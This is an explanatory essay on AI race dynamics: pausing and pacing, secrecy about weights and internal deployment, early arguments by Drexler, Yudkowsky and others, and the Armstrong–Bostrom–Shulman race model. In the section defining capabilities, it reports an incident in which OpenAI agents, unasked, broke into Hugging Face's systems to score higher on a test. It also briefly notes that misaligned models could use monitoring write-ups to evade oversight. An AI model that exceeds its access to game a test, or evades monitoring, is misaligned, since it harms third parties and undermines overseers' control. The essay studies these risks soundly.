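# Does Delay or Secrecy Make AI Development More Dangerous? The Case for Slowing, for Openness and for Acting Fast to Shape the Rules

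## What do delay, secrecy and speed mean in AI development?

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most powerful AI systems. They train each model with software that processes huge amounts of text, code and other data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's outputs. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run, copy and alter the model.

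A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models in existence at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be unremarkable today. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term for particularly capable general-purpose AI, while *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also includes specialised models, robots, and agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision). The difference matters little to the argument over speed.

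Capabilities are what an AI system is able to do, whatever its makers want it to do. Alignment is making the system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A more capable model is not automatically a better aligned one. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts. Nobody had asked them to. The breach hurt no one and cost little, but Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a swarm with similar misalignment and greater capabilities could have done catastrophic damage. (Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models and one of OpenAI's main rivals.)

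Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to cut precautions to avoid falling behind. A company that delays a model for two more months of testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor, while much of the harm from a careless release would fall on strangers. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for governments, which find it harder to accept safety measures that slow their own industry if they think other countries are not taking comparable ones.

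Recursive self-improvement means AI doing a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for the end point of that process, a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says the company had not reached it. The essay does report a partial version, in which Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase by May 2026, while people still chose which problems to work on. A developer's lead is how far it is ahead of the next developer, in time or capability. Recursive self-improvement raises the stakes of arguments about delay because a small lead could grow if the strongest model is also the best tool for building its successor. There would also be less time to react to unexpected problems.

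### Three choices that people run together

A developer at the frontier has to decide how fast to build, how much to disclose, and whether to act before others do or wait for them. One answer doesn't determine the others, though people tend to bundle them. A careful developer isn't necessarily slow and open, a reckless one isn't necessarily fast and secretive, and the company in front isn't necessarily the fast one.

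Suppose a company called Larch finishes training a model that can break into most corporate networks. Larch could be slow and secret by stopping work on stronger models for a year without telling anyone why. It could be slow and open by stopping for the same year and publishing the test results that alarmed its staff. It could be fast and open by starting on a larger model that week and putting the current model's weights and methods online. Or it could be fast and secret by starting on the larger model and saying nothing. We don't know whether Larch is first in any of these cases, because a rival it has never heard from may be six months ahead.

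Real proposals turn up in the less familiar corners too. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a suggestion by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard: the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, and everyone else should have access to it. That is slow and open at once. (Howard did not want to slow recursive self-improvement at all. The suggestion was about what people who do want to slow it ought to favour.)

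Any combination of these choices is possible, but one can still affect another. Disclosure by one developer, for example, can lead others to move faster. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that if a company publicly reveals a large shift of computing power towards its own internal research, competitors may feel they have to speed up theirs.

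### Kinds of delay

"Slowing down" can mean several things. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, included three: lowering the speed of AI progress in general (because funding declines, say), moving effort from work that leads more directly to danger into other work, and halting a category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe. Most people probably picture only the last. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a state needs largely the same apparatus to slow or steer AI development as it would to stop it, since all of these require someone to monitor training. A government could therefore start building that apparatus before deciding how much restraint it wants.

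A pause is a halt to training more capable models, for a set time or until some condition holds. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The leading developers who called for restraint in 2026 mostly meant pacing. Amodei uses it to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. By November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied the next day that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

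A pause is easier to define than pacing. Anthropic says a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Under Plan A, a proposal from the research group AI Futures Project, the United States and China would halt frontier development in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040, as summarised in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Pacing is vaguer. According to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* (September 2026), no company backing the idea had named a model that would arrive later because of it. The criticism has some merit, because a developer that adds a week of testing and one that leaves six months between generations can both claim to be pacing.

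A slowdown can be unilateral, with one actor slowing alone, or coordinated, with several slowing under a shared agreement or law. Anthropic concedes that one lab could pause tomorrow, but says this would mainly change who the front-runner is. A meaningful joint pause would need several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Verification is difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools that such a pause still lacks.

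A developer can delay training a stronger model, so that the model does not exist yet, or delay releasing one it has already trained, so that outsiders can't use it. OpenAI delayed release when it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, as *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes. In 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model after deciding that it posed unusual cybersecurity threats, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, seems to have had only delayed release in mind when he backed Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development. He said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook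 India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

AI companies have also delayed training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced his company to pause its model training, Axios reported. According to TechRadar, Anthropic stopped using some of its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward.

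These two kinds of delay protect against different dangers. Holding back a release keeps a hacking tool away from criminals, but it doesn't slow the developer, who can still use the model in-house, including to develop the next one. This use of a model inside the company, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. A company can therefore look slow to outsiders while developing AI at full speed. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of the model's development.

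### Kinds of secrecy

Secrecy, in this debate, means withholding from outsiders what a developer has built, knows, or does with its systems. Almost nobody defends withholding everything or publishing everything. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A post from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, concluded from this that each kind of information needs its own decision, because there is no single scale from secret to open.

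Frontier developers today have roughly two kinds of things worth hiding, model weights and research methods, both of which help others obtain the technology. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them, which lets anyone run and alter it. Methods include the training data and how the developer prepared it, which companies usually describe only briefly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that companies have legitimate reasons for this (intellectual property, competitive advantage and security), but add that withholding these details can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

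Information about capabilities, internal use and incidents does little to help an outsider build a model, but it helps a great deal in judging whether the developer is behaving sensibly. The leading companies already have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, according to Bengio and colleagues. The gap may widen. Of the 20 interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* who gave a clear view on whether labs would release models capable of doing AI research, half expected labs to keep them internal and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and some interviewees pointed to forces that work against secrecy, such as the pressure to make money from new capabilities, leaks, and a culture of boasting. Charnock and colleagues propose questions that developers could answer about internal models, including how long they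 work without a human steering them, what proportion of the changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews, and who inside the company has access.

Safety findings don't fit neatly into either group. A detailed account of how a company monitors its models could help another lab protect its own models, but it could also help an attacker evade the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues count misaligned models among the possible readers of such an account.

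It also matters whether a developer is hiding things from rivals, governments or the public, because keeping a secret from one group doesn't mean keeping it from the others. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, stayed hidden from most of Congress while Soviet spies were reporting on it. A developer can aim for the opposite, informing the government but not rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public high-level summaries and sharing sensitive details with regulators and with trusted outside auditors under confidentiality agreements. A developer can also share information about a model without giving access to it. Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing it, so outsiders knew roughly what the model could do but couldn't use it.

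### Moving first

"First" is also ambiguous. A company can be first to reach a capability or to adopt a precaution, and a government can be first to write rules. Outlook India reported that when Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, Anthropic committed to it on its own, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic did not have to train anything faster to be first to adopt this precaution.

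The strategy behind such moves is the "race to the top", in which a company competes successfully while adopting safety practices that its rivals then feel pressure to match. Amodei says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that the strategy can work even if the company does not lead the field. But he admits that it works better for a company that does lead, and that leading speeds everyone up.

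### The claims in dispute

Most of the disagreement comes down to six claims.

- Delay buys time for safety, because people can use the extra months or years to learn how to align and control models before those models become dangerous.
- Delay backfires, either because reckless developers catch up with careful ones or because it stores up a sudden jump in capabilities for later.
- Secrecy denies dangerous knowledge to people who would misuse it or build on it carelessly.
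- Secrecy removes oversight, since nobody outside can correct a mistake or an abuse of power that they can't see.
- Early action sets norms that later and less careful actors find themselves following.
- Early action starts the race, or speeds it up, by showing others what is possible and giving them someone to beat.

Several of these claims are compatible, even though they seem contradictory, because they concern different kinds of delay, secrecy or early action. The worry that reckless developers will catch up applies mainly to a slowdown they can ignore, which is how Anthropic states it. The worry about a sudden jump in AI capabilities after a pause applies even if everyone complies. It rests on the idea of an overhang, which is unused computing power or knowledge that builds up during a pause and that developers could use at once when it ends. A related problem could arise before the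 pause ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* observes that computing power keeps growing during a pause that both sides honour, so a project that later broke the agreement in secret would take less time to reach the frontier at which development had paused.

The case for secrecy is most plausible for weights and methods. The case against it concerns what the developer is doing with its most powerful systems. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) makes this argument about AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task, warning of loss of control of the AI and of power concentrated in a few hands. A developer could therefore guard its weights closely and still report every incident to a regulator. The two claims about early action are harder to separate, at least for a company that thinks it must build frontier models to influence how others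 build them.

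## How did early writers argue that moving fast would change what powerful actors do?

Both claims about early action predate the companies now arguing over them. Between 1986 and 2012, a few writers, most of them outside large laboratories, tried to work out how entrenched actors would respond to advanced AI and nanotechnology. An entrenched actor is a government, military or company whose existing power or profits shape how it responds to new technology. The writers hoped that someone with better motives could develop these technologies first and so change what the entrenched actors found worth doing. Only Yudkowsky, and Goertzel and Pitt writing together, plainly asked for AI to arrive sooner, while Drexler wanted a lead and Cascio and Hibbard wanted openness.

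### Why not just stop?

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler wrote mostly about assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. But he treated advanced AI as equally dangerous and examined ways to stop both.

Drexler argued that individual researchers can refuse to do the work, but others will carry on. A country can ban it, but popular pressure only works where the people hold power, so the most a successful movement could achieve is to give the lead to a more repressive state. He thought a large but incomplete success would be a disaster for the democracies. He thought a worldwide ban would be better, but nearly impossible. Nuclear weapons need particular isotopes of rare metals, so a treaty can define what is forbidden. Ordinary biochemistry and computing lead to nanotechnology and AI by small steps, each with medical, military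 or economic benefits, and no step is an obvious place to stop. Inspectors also can't find software the way they find a reactor. To enforce a ban by war, one power would have to conquer rivals armed with nuclear weapons, watch the whole world indefinitely, and resist building the technology itself.

He was almost as critical of the opposite course, an all-out secret programme. He argued that too many people would work on it for too many years for it to stay secret. Soviet analysts would learn enough to fear a decisive weapon, and Soviet leaders might attack while they still could.

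Drexler proposed that the democracies keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution". They would use it to work with assemblers in sealed laboratories, keep the technical details of the first ones secret, and build "active shields", automated defences that protect without threatening anyone. The institutions in charge would be as open as their mission allowed and would offer the Soviet Union a role. If the democracies were strong and did not interfere with other governments' control of their own territory, rivals would presumably see no advantage in attacking.

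Drexler argued for being ahead, which isn't the same as going as fast as possible. He wanted activists to press for selective delay, so that particular threats arrived after the defences against them, and he worried that leaders who thought they were losing would panic. But a lead may not be "comfortable" if, as he also wrote, a lag of a single day could be fatal with fast replicators or advanced AI. If rivals believe that, they have a strong reason to act before the leader finishes, however reassuring the leader's institutions are, and Drexler conceded that strength makes a non-threatening posture harder to maintain. His premise that a hacker in a basement could make a strategic breakthrough has also dated, because training a frontier model currently takes a vast number of specialised chips, which inspectors have at least some hope of counting.

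*Policy and Prospects*, a chapter in a later book on nanotechnology from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, uses a scenario to show how delay and secrecy could change what a technology is used for. Trade disputes over older technologies weaken cooperation on the new one, and economic rivalry leads each country to keep its research secret. Military planners, who must prepare for what a rival can do regardless of its intentions, then take over the work. Nanotechnology is developed as weapons in an arms race, when it might have been developed as medicine. This is only a scenario, but it clearly expresses the idea that interests become entrenched as a technology matures.

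### A deadline to beat

In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty and self-taught, started from a similar fear of nanotechnology but concluded that far more haste was needed. He used "Singularity" to mean the technological creation of an intelligence greater than human. He planned to reach it with a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, using each improvement to make the next. He announced the plan on 1 January 2000 on the Extropians list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, with a target date of 2010 if work began soon.

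The date came from a comparison. Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody changed the pace of work on it: nanotechnology around 2010, AI around 2020, and the copying of human minds into computers around 2040. He expected military organisations to develop nanotechnology at full speed and then use it for blackmail or attack, quite possibly killing everyone. Thirty years was too much ground for mind-copying to make up. AI was only ten years behind, and he thought it relatively easy to accelerate with money and people. So the plan was to pull AI forward to 2010 and preferably 2005. (A paper on nanotechnology and war in the Foresight Institute's archives started from comparable fears and arrived at an integrated international security system, while admitting that the intermediate steps needed unprecedented cooperation.)

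A small non-profit couldn't build a seed AI at that speed, so Yudkowsky wanted to give the software industry a profit motive to help. Volunteers would develop the core of the AI as open-source software, meaning code that anyone may read, use and improve, as they had with the Linux operating system. The first product would be a modest tool that helped programmers write and debug code. He put information technology at about half of American capital spending, so he expected companies to adopt anything that made software noticeably cheaper, and then to pay for better versions. That would bring in more volunteers and computing power, until a final project could rent enough hardware to run the seed AI. He guessed that the effort could start with about $100,000.

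Yudkowsky mainly hoped that governments would not be paying attention. His plan lists "no interference from politicians" among the conditions for the safest path, and he had dropped an earlier idea of running the final program across the internet largely because it made such a tempting target for regulators. If governments banned the work, he thought the project should be ready to move to Australia or China, or to go underground. Being visibly ready to leave might prevent a ban by showing legislators that they would only drive the industry abroad. This is the most explicit claim in any of these texts that early action would change a government's decision, though Yudkowsky gave the tactic only a slight chance of working.

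Yudkowsky had mixed views about keeping AI projects quiet. In *Re: The next 100 months*, from October 1999, he had told the same list that he hoped the Singularity Institute, the non-profit he wanted to set up, would announce a working AI in July 2007 without anybody using the word "Singularity". A correspondent pointed out that a press release from the Singularity Institute would probably contain the word. Yudkowsky agreed, and accepted the broader point that a project that keeps too quiet doesn't get the resources it needs. He decided in favour of honesty, partly because he thought opponents would accuse the project of ending the world whether or not it admitted anything.

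The plan also contains a small piece of decision theory, and it's worth working through because the later reversal turns on it. Each possible action *A* gives each possible future *F* some probability, and each future has some value, so the value of the action is

V(*A*) = Σ P(*F* | *A*) × V(*F*).

In Yudkowsky's example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity, while another has chances of 20% and 45%. He doesn't assign values to the outcomes. If the Singularity is worth 1, war is worth −*L*, and everything else is worth 0, then the first action is worth 0.5 − 0.3*L* and the second 0.45 − 0.2*L*. The second is better when *L* is above 0.5, so anyone who thinks the war would be more than half as bad as the Singularity would be good should give up some chance of the Singularity to make war less likely.

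The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the Singularity the same value however it comes about. Yudkowsky was open about this, writing that extinction was too close for anyone to be picky about which kind of Singularity they got. If war scores −1, the first action is worth 0.2, but that value drops to zero if one Singularity in five goes as badly as the war. If hurrying raises that proportion, it can be the wrong choice even when the Singularity arrives before nanotechnology.

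### Give it up or open it up

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in the *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could let small groups cause mass destruction, because these technologies depend more on knowledge than on rare materials. He proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Cascio (2004), in *Open the Future*, recalls debating Joy that month and describes the proposal as a top-down international regime modeled on the control of nuclear weapons.

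One reply to Joy, *The Invisible Future*, complained that every dramatic technology attracts a wildly optimistic chorus and a dourly pessimistic one, and that people too easily dismiss the pessimists as Luddites. Its examples of serious doubters about nuclear technology are Oppenheimer after the war and Einstein in 1939. Einstein is a strange example, because his 1939 letter asked President Roosevelt for watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action. His early warning did change what a powerful government did, but it did so by helping to start the programme that built the American bomb.

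Cascio, a futurist, thought that bans would defeat Joy's purpose by driving dangerous work into secretive organisations that answer to nobody. His examples were the US National Security Agency, the agricultural company Monsanto and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. He argued that if developers published their work, a few criminals would misuse it, but millions of people could look for flaws and build defences. He imagined air-quality monitors sending suspicious readings to volunteers' computers across the country, so that thousands of biologists could start on a countermeasure without waiting for an official laboratory.

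Cascio touches on early action in only one sentence, suggesting that developers who open their research voluntarily could set off a virtuous cycle, in which early successes bring in more participants and research and "greater influence over policy". This implies that success would move governments, but Cascio doesn't develop the claim or call for AI to come sooner, and recommends cautious steps. Cascio also argues that no nation will honour a ban, because none will risk falling behind its competitors, but such a nation won't publish its best work either. Openness can avoid this problem only if the best work belongs to people outside government, as was mostly true of software in 2004.

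Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was more worried about the people who would own the machines. In *Open Source AI* (2008), he argued that those who design and pay for superhuman AI will be acting for all of humanity, whether they like it or not, much as elected officials act for voters. Agents with so much to gain will be tempted to serve themselves, he thought, and the usual protection is to let the people they represent see what they are doing. He therefore wanted the law to recognise AI's designers and funders as humanity's agents and require them to publish their designs. Outside experts could then search for errors, and the public would be more willing to cooperate because it was not shut out.

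Hibbard argued that secrecy about AI would protect the wrong people. He accepted that the world had arguably benefited from secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons, but thought AI was different. An elite that uses such weapons has reasons to hold back, because it destroys productive capacity and loses its legitimacy. If it used superhuman AI selfishly, it would instead get richer and stronger, and could use the AI to stop anyone else from building their own.

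Hibbard expected progress towards human-level AI to be gradual, and he didn't see delay as a threat. He thought voice interfaces and household robots would get people thinking about AI, and then debating its politics, while there was still time. Even a human-level machine, he thought, might need years or decades of learning before any explosive growth in intelligence. Speed matters in his paper only when he answers the objection that open code helps malicious builders by saying that competent and benign people have to out-compete them. He didn't oppose rules either. A list of his writings includes a 2006 comment that the Singularity Institute's conference should have had a speaker in favour of regulating AI without banning it. Hibbard (2016) returned to the subject in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, where his goal was overwhelming public opposition to secret,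 large-scale AI projects.

People encountered conversational AI in daily life, as he predicted, and politicians started to argue about it. But people encountered it as a product, and the most capable designs stayed private, so the public debate he wanted has happened largely without the transparency he thought would keep it honest.

### Start early, finish slowly

The "sooner is safer" argument appears most directly in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). Goertzel and Pitt drew on their work on OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like those of people. They doubted that anyone could guarantee that such a system would be friendly to humans, and looked for ways to improve the odds. Their ninth recommendation was to develop advanced AGI "sooner not later".

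Much of the paper's case rests on the claim that a ban would fail. Goertzel and Pitt imagined an "AGI Sputnik moment", a demonstration that convinces the public and policymakers that human-level AI is close. Some nations might then ban the technology, but others would see how much they could gain and continue, while diplomats negotiated at the usual pace. Cheating would be hard to detect, since AI research produces nothing like a nuclear test, which foreign instruments can pick up. A failed ban could be worse than none, because the work would move to states with less interest in ethics.

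Goertzel and Pitt thought banning AI before such a moment would be no easier, because its existing users were entrenched. Wall Street firms would not give up automated trading while foreign competitors kept it, and the American military needed AI for planning and logistics. A regulator would also struggle to separate these tools from early AGI, since a workshop of a dozen specialists had failed to agree on a test. They added that there are few good historical examples of an advanced economy slowing a vaguely defined and widely useful technology because of speculative long-term risks.

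That last claim is weaker than it looks, because each qualification removes a possible counterexample. They say nuclear power doesn't count because the technology is confined to one sector and the risks are immediate. The American government restricted exports of strong encryption for decades, but its security worries were not speculative. Genetically modified crops come closer. Hibbard approvingly quotes Stewart Brand's account of a 2008 talk, according to which the biologist Craig Venter believed that poor transparency and regulation, together with irrational opposition, had crippled the field. Once the description fits only AI, the lack of precedents is weak evidence about whether governments could slow it.

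If a ban can't hold, it matters who builds AGI and with what tools. Goertzel and Pitt wanted working systems and ethical theory to develop together as soon as possible, before the technical infrastructure became so good that people who cared less about ethics could "rush ahead with brute force approaches". Early work would remove the temptation to take such shortcuts, which become easier for everyone, including careless developers, the longer the work is delayed.

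The same list of nine also includes advice to keep the early stages of recursive self-improvement relatively slow, with a lot of human involvement. A project that starts early can spend years on systems too weak to do much harm, which a later project with better tools and more rivals may not get the chance to do. Read this way, "sooner" refers to when the work starts, and the dangerous part should still go slowly.

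They were less sure about openness than their title suggests, and said they would not argue rigorously for it. Terrorists had made little use of dangerous knowledge already in textbooks, apparently because people who join such groups seldom have the skills to apply it, but nobody could say how far that protection extended. A secret project wasn't obviously safer, since outsiders can seize it, members can defect, and its leaders can go bad.

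### Do the premises hold?

Together, these texts supply an argument that none of them gives in full. The argument is that careful people should build early, while they can still influence the field, because interests become harder to change over time, early systems are weak enough to correct, and a visible success changes what others find worthwhile.

Interests do become entrenched, but early builders help to entrench them. Yudkowsky planned to create an industry that profited from AI, assuming that its financial interests would favor good outcomes. Such an industry will also resist anyone who later wants to slow it down, and the plan doesn't account for the point at which that resistance stops being useful and becomes a problem. Still, financial interests haven't fixed people's opinions as firmly as the premise suggests. By 2026 the heads of leading AI companies, with enormous sums at stake,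 were calling for a slower pace, though calling for a slowdown is easier than carrying one out.

The idea that people can correct weak systems has better support. The Hugging Face breach, which did little damage and led OpenAI to pause training, is roughly how correction is supposed to go. But the premise is a reason to spend a long time with weak systems, and speed shortens that time. A project that begins in 2000 and reaches dangerous capabilities in 2030 gets thirty years of practice, while one that gets there in 2005 has five. Goertzel and Pitt wanted something like the longer path. Yudkowsky's seed AI was to improve itself until it could decide what to do next, which leaves very little room for correction at the end. There is also no guarantee that lessons carry over, since a fix that works on a system too simple to notice its overseers may fail on one that can. (Whether waiting makes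 the later climb steeper is a separate question, and the heart of the debate about overhangs.)

Success does change what others find worthwhile, but often not in the direction the people who achieved it wanted. Goertzel and Pitt named their imagined breakthrough after Sputnik, which is a counterexample to Cascio's virtuous cycle. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the United States poured money into rockets rather than adopting Soviet attitudes to space. A success spreads caution only if rivals believe the caution helped it succeed. That is plausible for open-source software, because outside scrutiny can make a program better at its job, and it explains why Cascio and Hibbard found the analogy so attractive. It is less plausible for safety testing, which a rival can leave out while copying everything else. The modern "race to the top" needs customers, employees or governments to reward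 the testing, and the early writers hardly discussed who would do so.

These writers never tested their argument themselves, because neither OpenCog nor the Singularity Institute built a system that rivals felt they had to match. OpenAI, founded in 2015 with some of the same hopes and far more money, gave openness a more serious trial. The original reason for haste also looks weaker now. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology deadline passed with no assemblers and no nanotechnological war, so a successful rush to superhuman AI by 2010 would have taken an enormous risk to escape a danger that wasn't coming on that schedule.

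### Changes of mind

The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, and soon afterwards Yudkowsky added a note to the plan declaring much of it obsolete. He wrote that the institute did not currently intend to develop AI through an open-source project and that an AI industry might be unnecessary. Instead, a private research team would build the seed AI in three stages.

According to the note, Yudkowsky dropped openness because he now thought a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had believed, not because he had become more cautious. Openness had been a way to get free labour, which he now thought he could do without. The note keeps the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder.

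Yudkowsky then began to show signs of caution. *Creating Friendly AI*, which he wrote for the institute in 2001, includes a safeguard called a "controlled ascent", in which programmers ask the AI to hold off on very rapid self-improvement while they catch up on making it friendly. This delay would come at the last moment, in a project still meant to reach the Singularity, so it shows a new concern with how the Singularity arrived and what kind it was, more than a wish for it to arrive later.

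By 2008 Hibbard was describing Yudkowsky as holding that only strict constraints on AI's design would avert disaster, and asking who would enforce them if not governments. He wondered whether the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, meant to build a friendly AI that would take control of the world before governments or richer competitors could react. Meanwhile, the institute had partly returned to openness. Goertzel became its director of research in early 2007, and under him it sponsored OpenCog. Hibbard also grew closer to the institute. According to his own list, he won its prize for the best paper on AGI safety at a 2012 conference and became a research associate that December.

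Yudkowsky had fully reversed his position on speed by March 2023, when he wrote in *Time* magazine that an AI much smarter than people would most likely kill everyone if anyone built it under present conditions. Under the formula from 2000, that belief changes the Singularity from the largest gain available into the largest loss, so every action that brings it closer counts as harmful. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for any state or army, and for governments to track chip sales. Drexler had considered a worldwide ban in 1986 and judged it almost impossible to enforce.

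## What do models of an AI race say about speed and information?

Drexler wanted the democracies to keep a large enough lead to proceed with caution, but he never said how large. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offered an answer in a few pages of game theory. A journal version followed in 2016, and several later models extend or challenge it.

In one model of an AI race, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI, which will be enormously valuable to the winner if it works. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so a winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster, however careful the losers were.

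A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer the disaster. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They can get there step by step, with each team cutting its precautions slightly because the others just did.

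A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so both are measured in the same units. A team with a 0.2 lead in capability can choose a safety level 0.2 higher than its rival's and still tie.

### How much caution a lead buys

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the gap between them the lead, Δ. Suppose the leader picks a safety of *s*. If the other team lets it win, that team expects (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and is then worth 1 − *e* to the loser. If the other team wants to win instead, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. A working AI of its own is worth 1, so it expects just under *s* − Δ. It will therefore undercut the leader whenever

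*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

So the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/*e*, or 1 if that fraction is bigger than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.5, the other team would expect a payoff of 0.25 from letting it win and almost 0.3 from cutting corners, so it would cut corners. At 0.4, the two options are worth the same to the other team.

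The table gives the chance of disaster for other values.

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Only the ratio of lead to enmity matters, so doubling the lead does as much good as halving the enmity. A comfortable lead, in Drexler's sense, is one at least as large as the enmity. This is the most direct formal support for wanting a careful developer to be well ahead. It also supports reducing enmity between rivals, which can be done without building anything.

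The model also implies that if the teams are exactly level, safety falls to zero and disaster is certain, even when enmity is tiny. There is reason to be suspicious of this result, because it depends on assuming that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead, and that teams can trade away safety in arbitrarily small amounts. Real developers can't be sure that a week less testing will put them in front.

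### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, because a team can gain at most 1 point by dropping all its precautions. They then compared three cases.

In the first case, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *es* more than losing. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, in which case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*), again capped at 1.

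If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to the same cap, so less capable teams take more risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, as before, where Δ is now the gap between the top two teams.

Putting numbers into their formulas for the overall chance of disaster gives the following.

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know everyone's |
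|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team then can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway.

Information about rivals can raise or lower the danger. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too, which is rare when µ is large. When everything is public, even two very capable teams will cut corners if they are close, and close finishes are much more common than fields of only weak teams. But some trailing teams also learn that they have no hope of winning, and in the second row this effect is stronger.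 The paper's abstract says that danger increases the more teams know about each other, but its own formulas show that this is not always true.

The result about ignorance also seems hard to apply. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. A company that has trained several generations of frontier models, and can test them against the ones its competitors sell, knows far more than that.

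### More teams

Adding teams increases the danger in most of the model's cases. With public information, this is because the best two teams are closer together on average when more teams draw capabilities from the same range. The expected gap between them is µ/(*n* + 1), so it halves when the field goes from two teams to five. A new entrant that is far behind the top two changes nothing. When information is private and µ is large, however, an extra team reduces the danger by making a weak winner less likely (3% falls to about 1% in the table).

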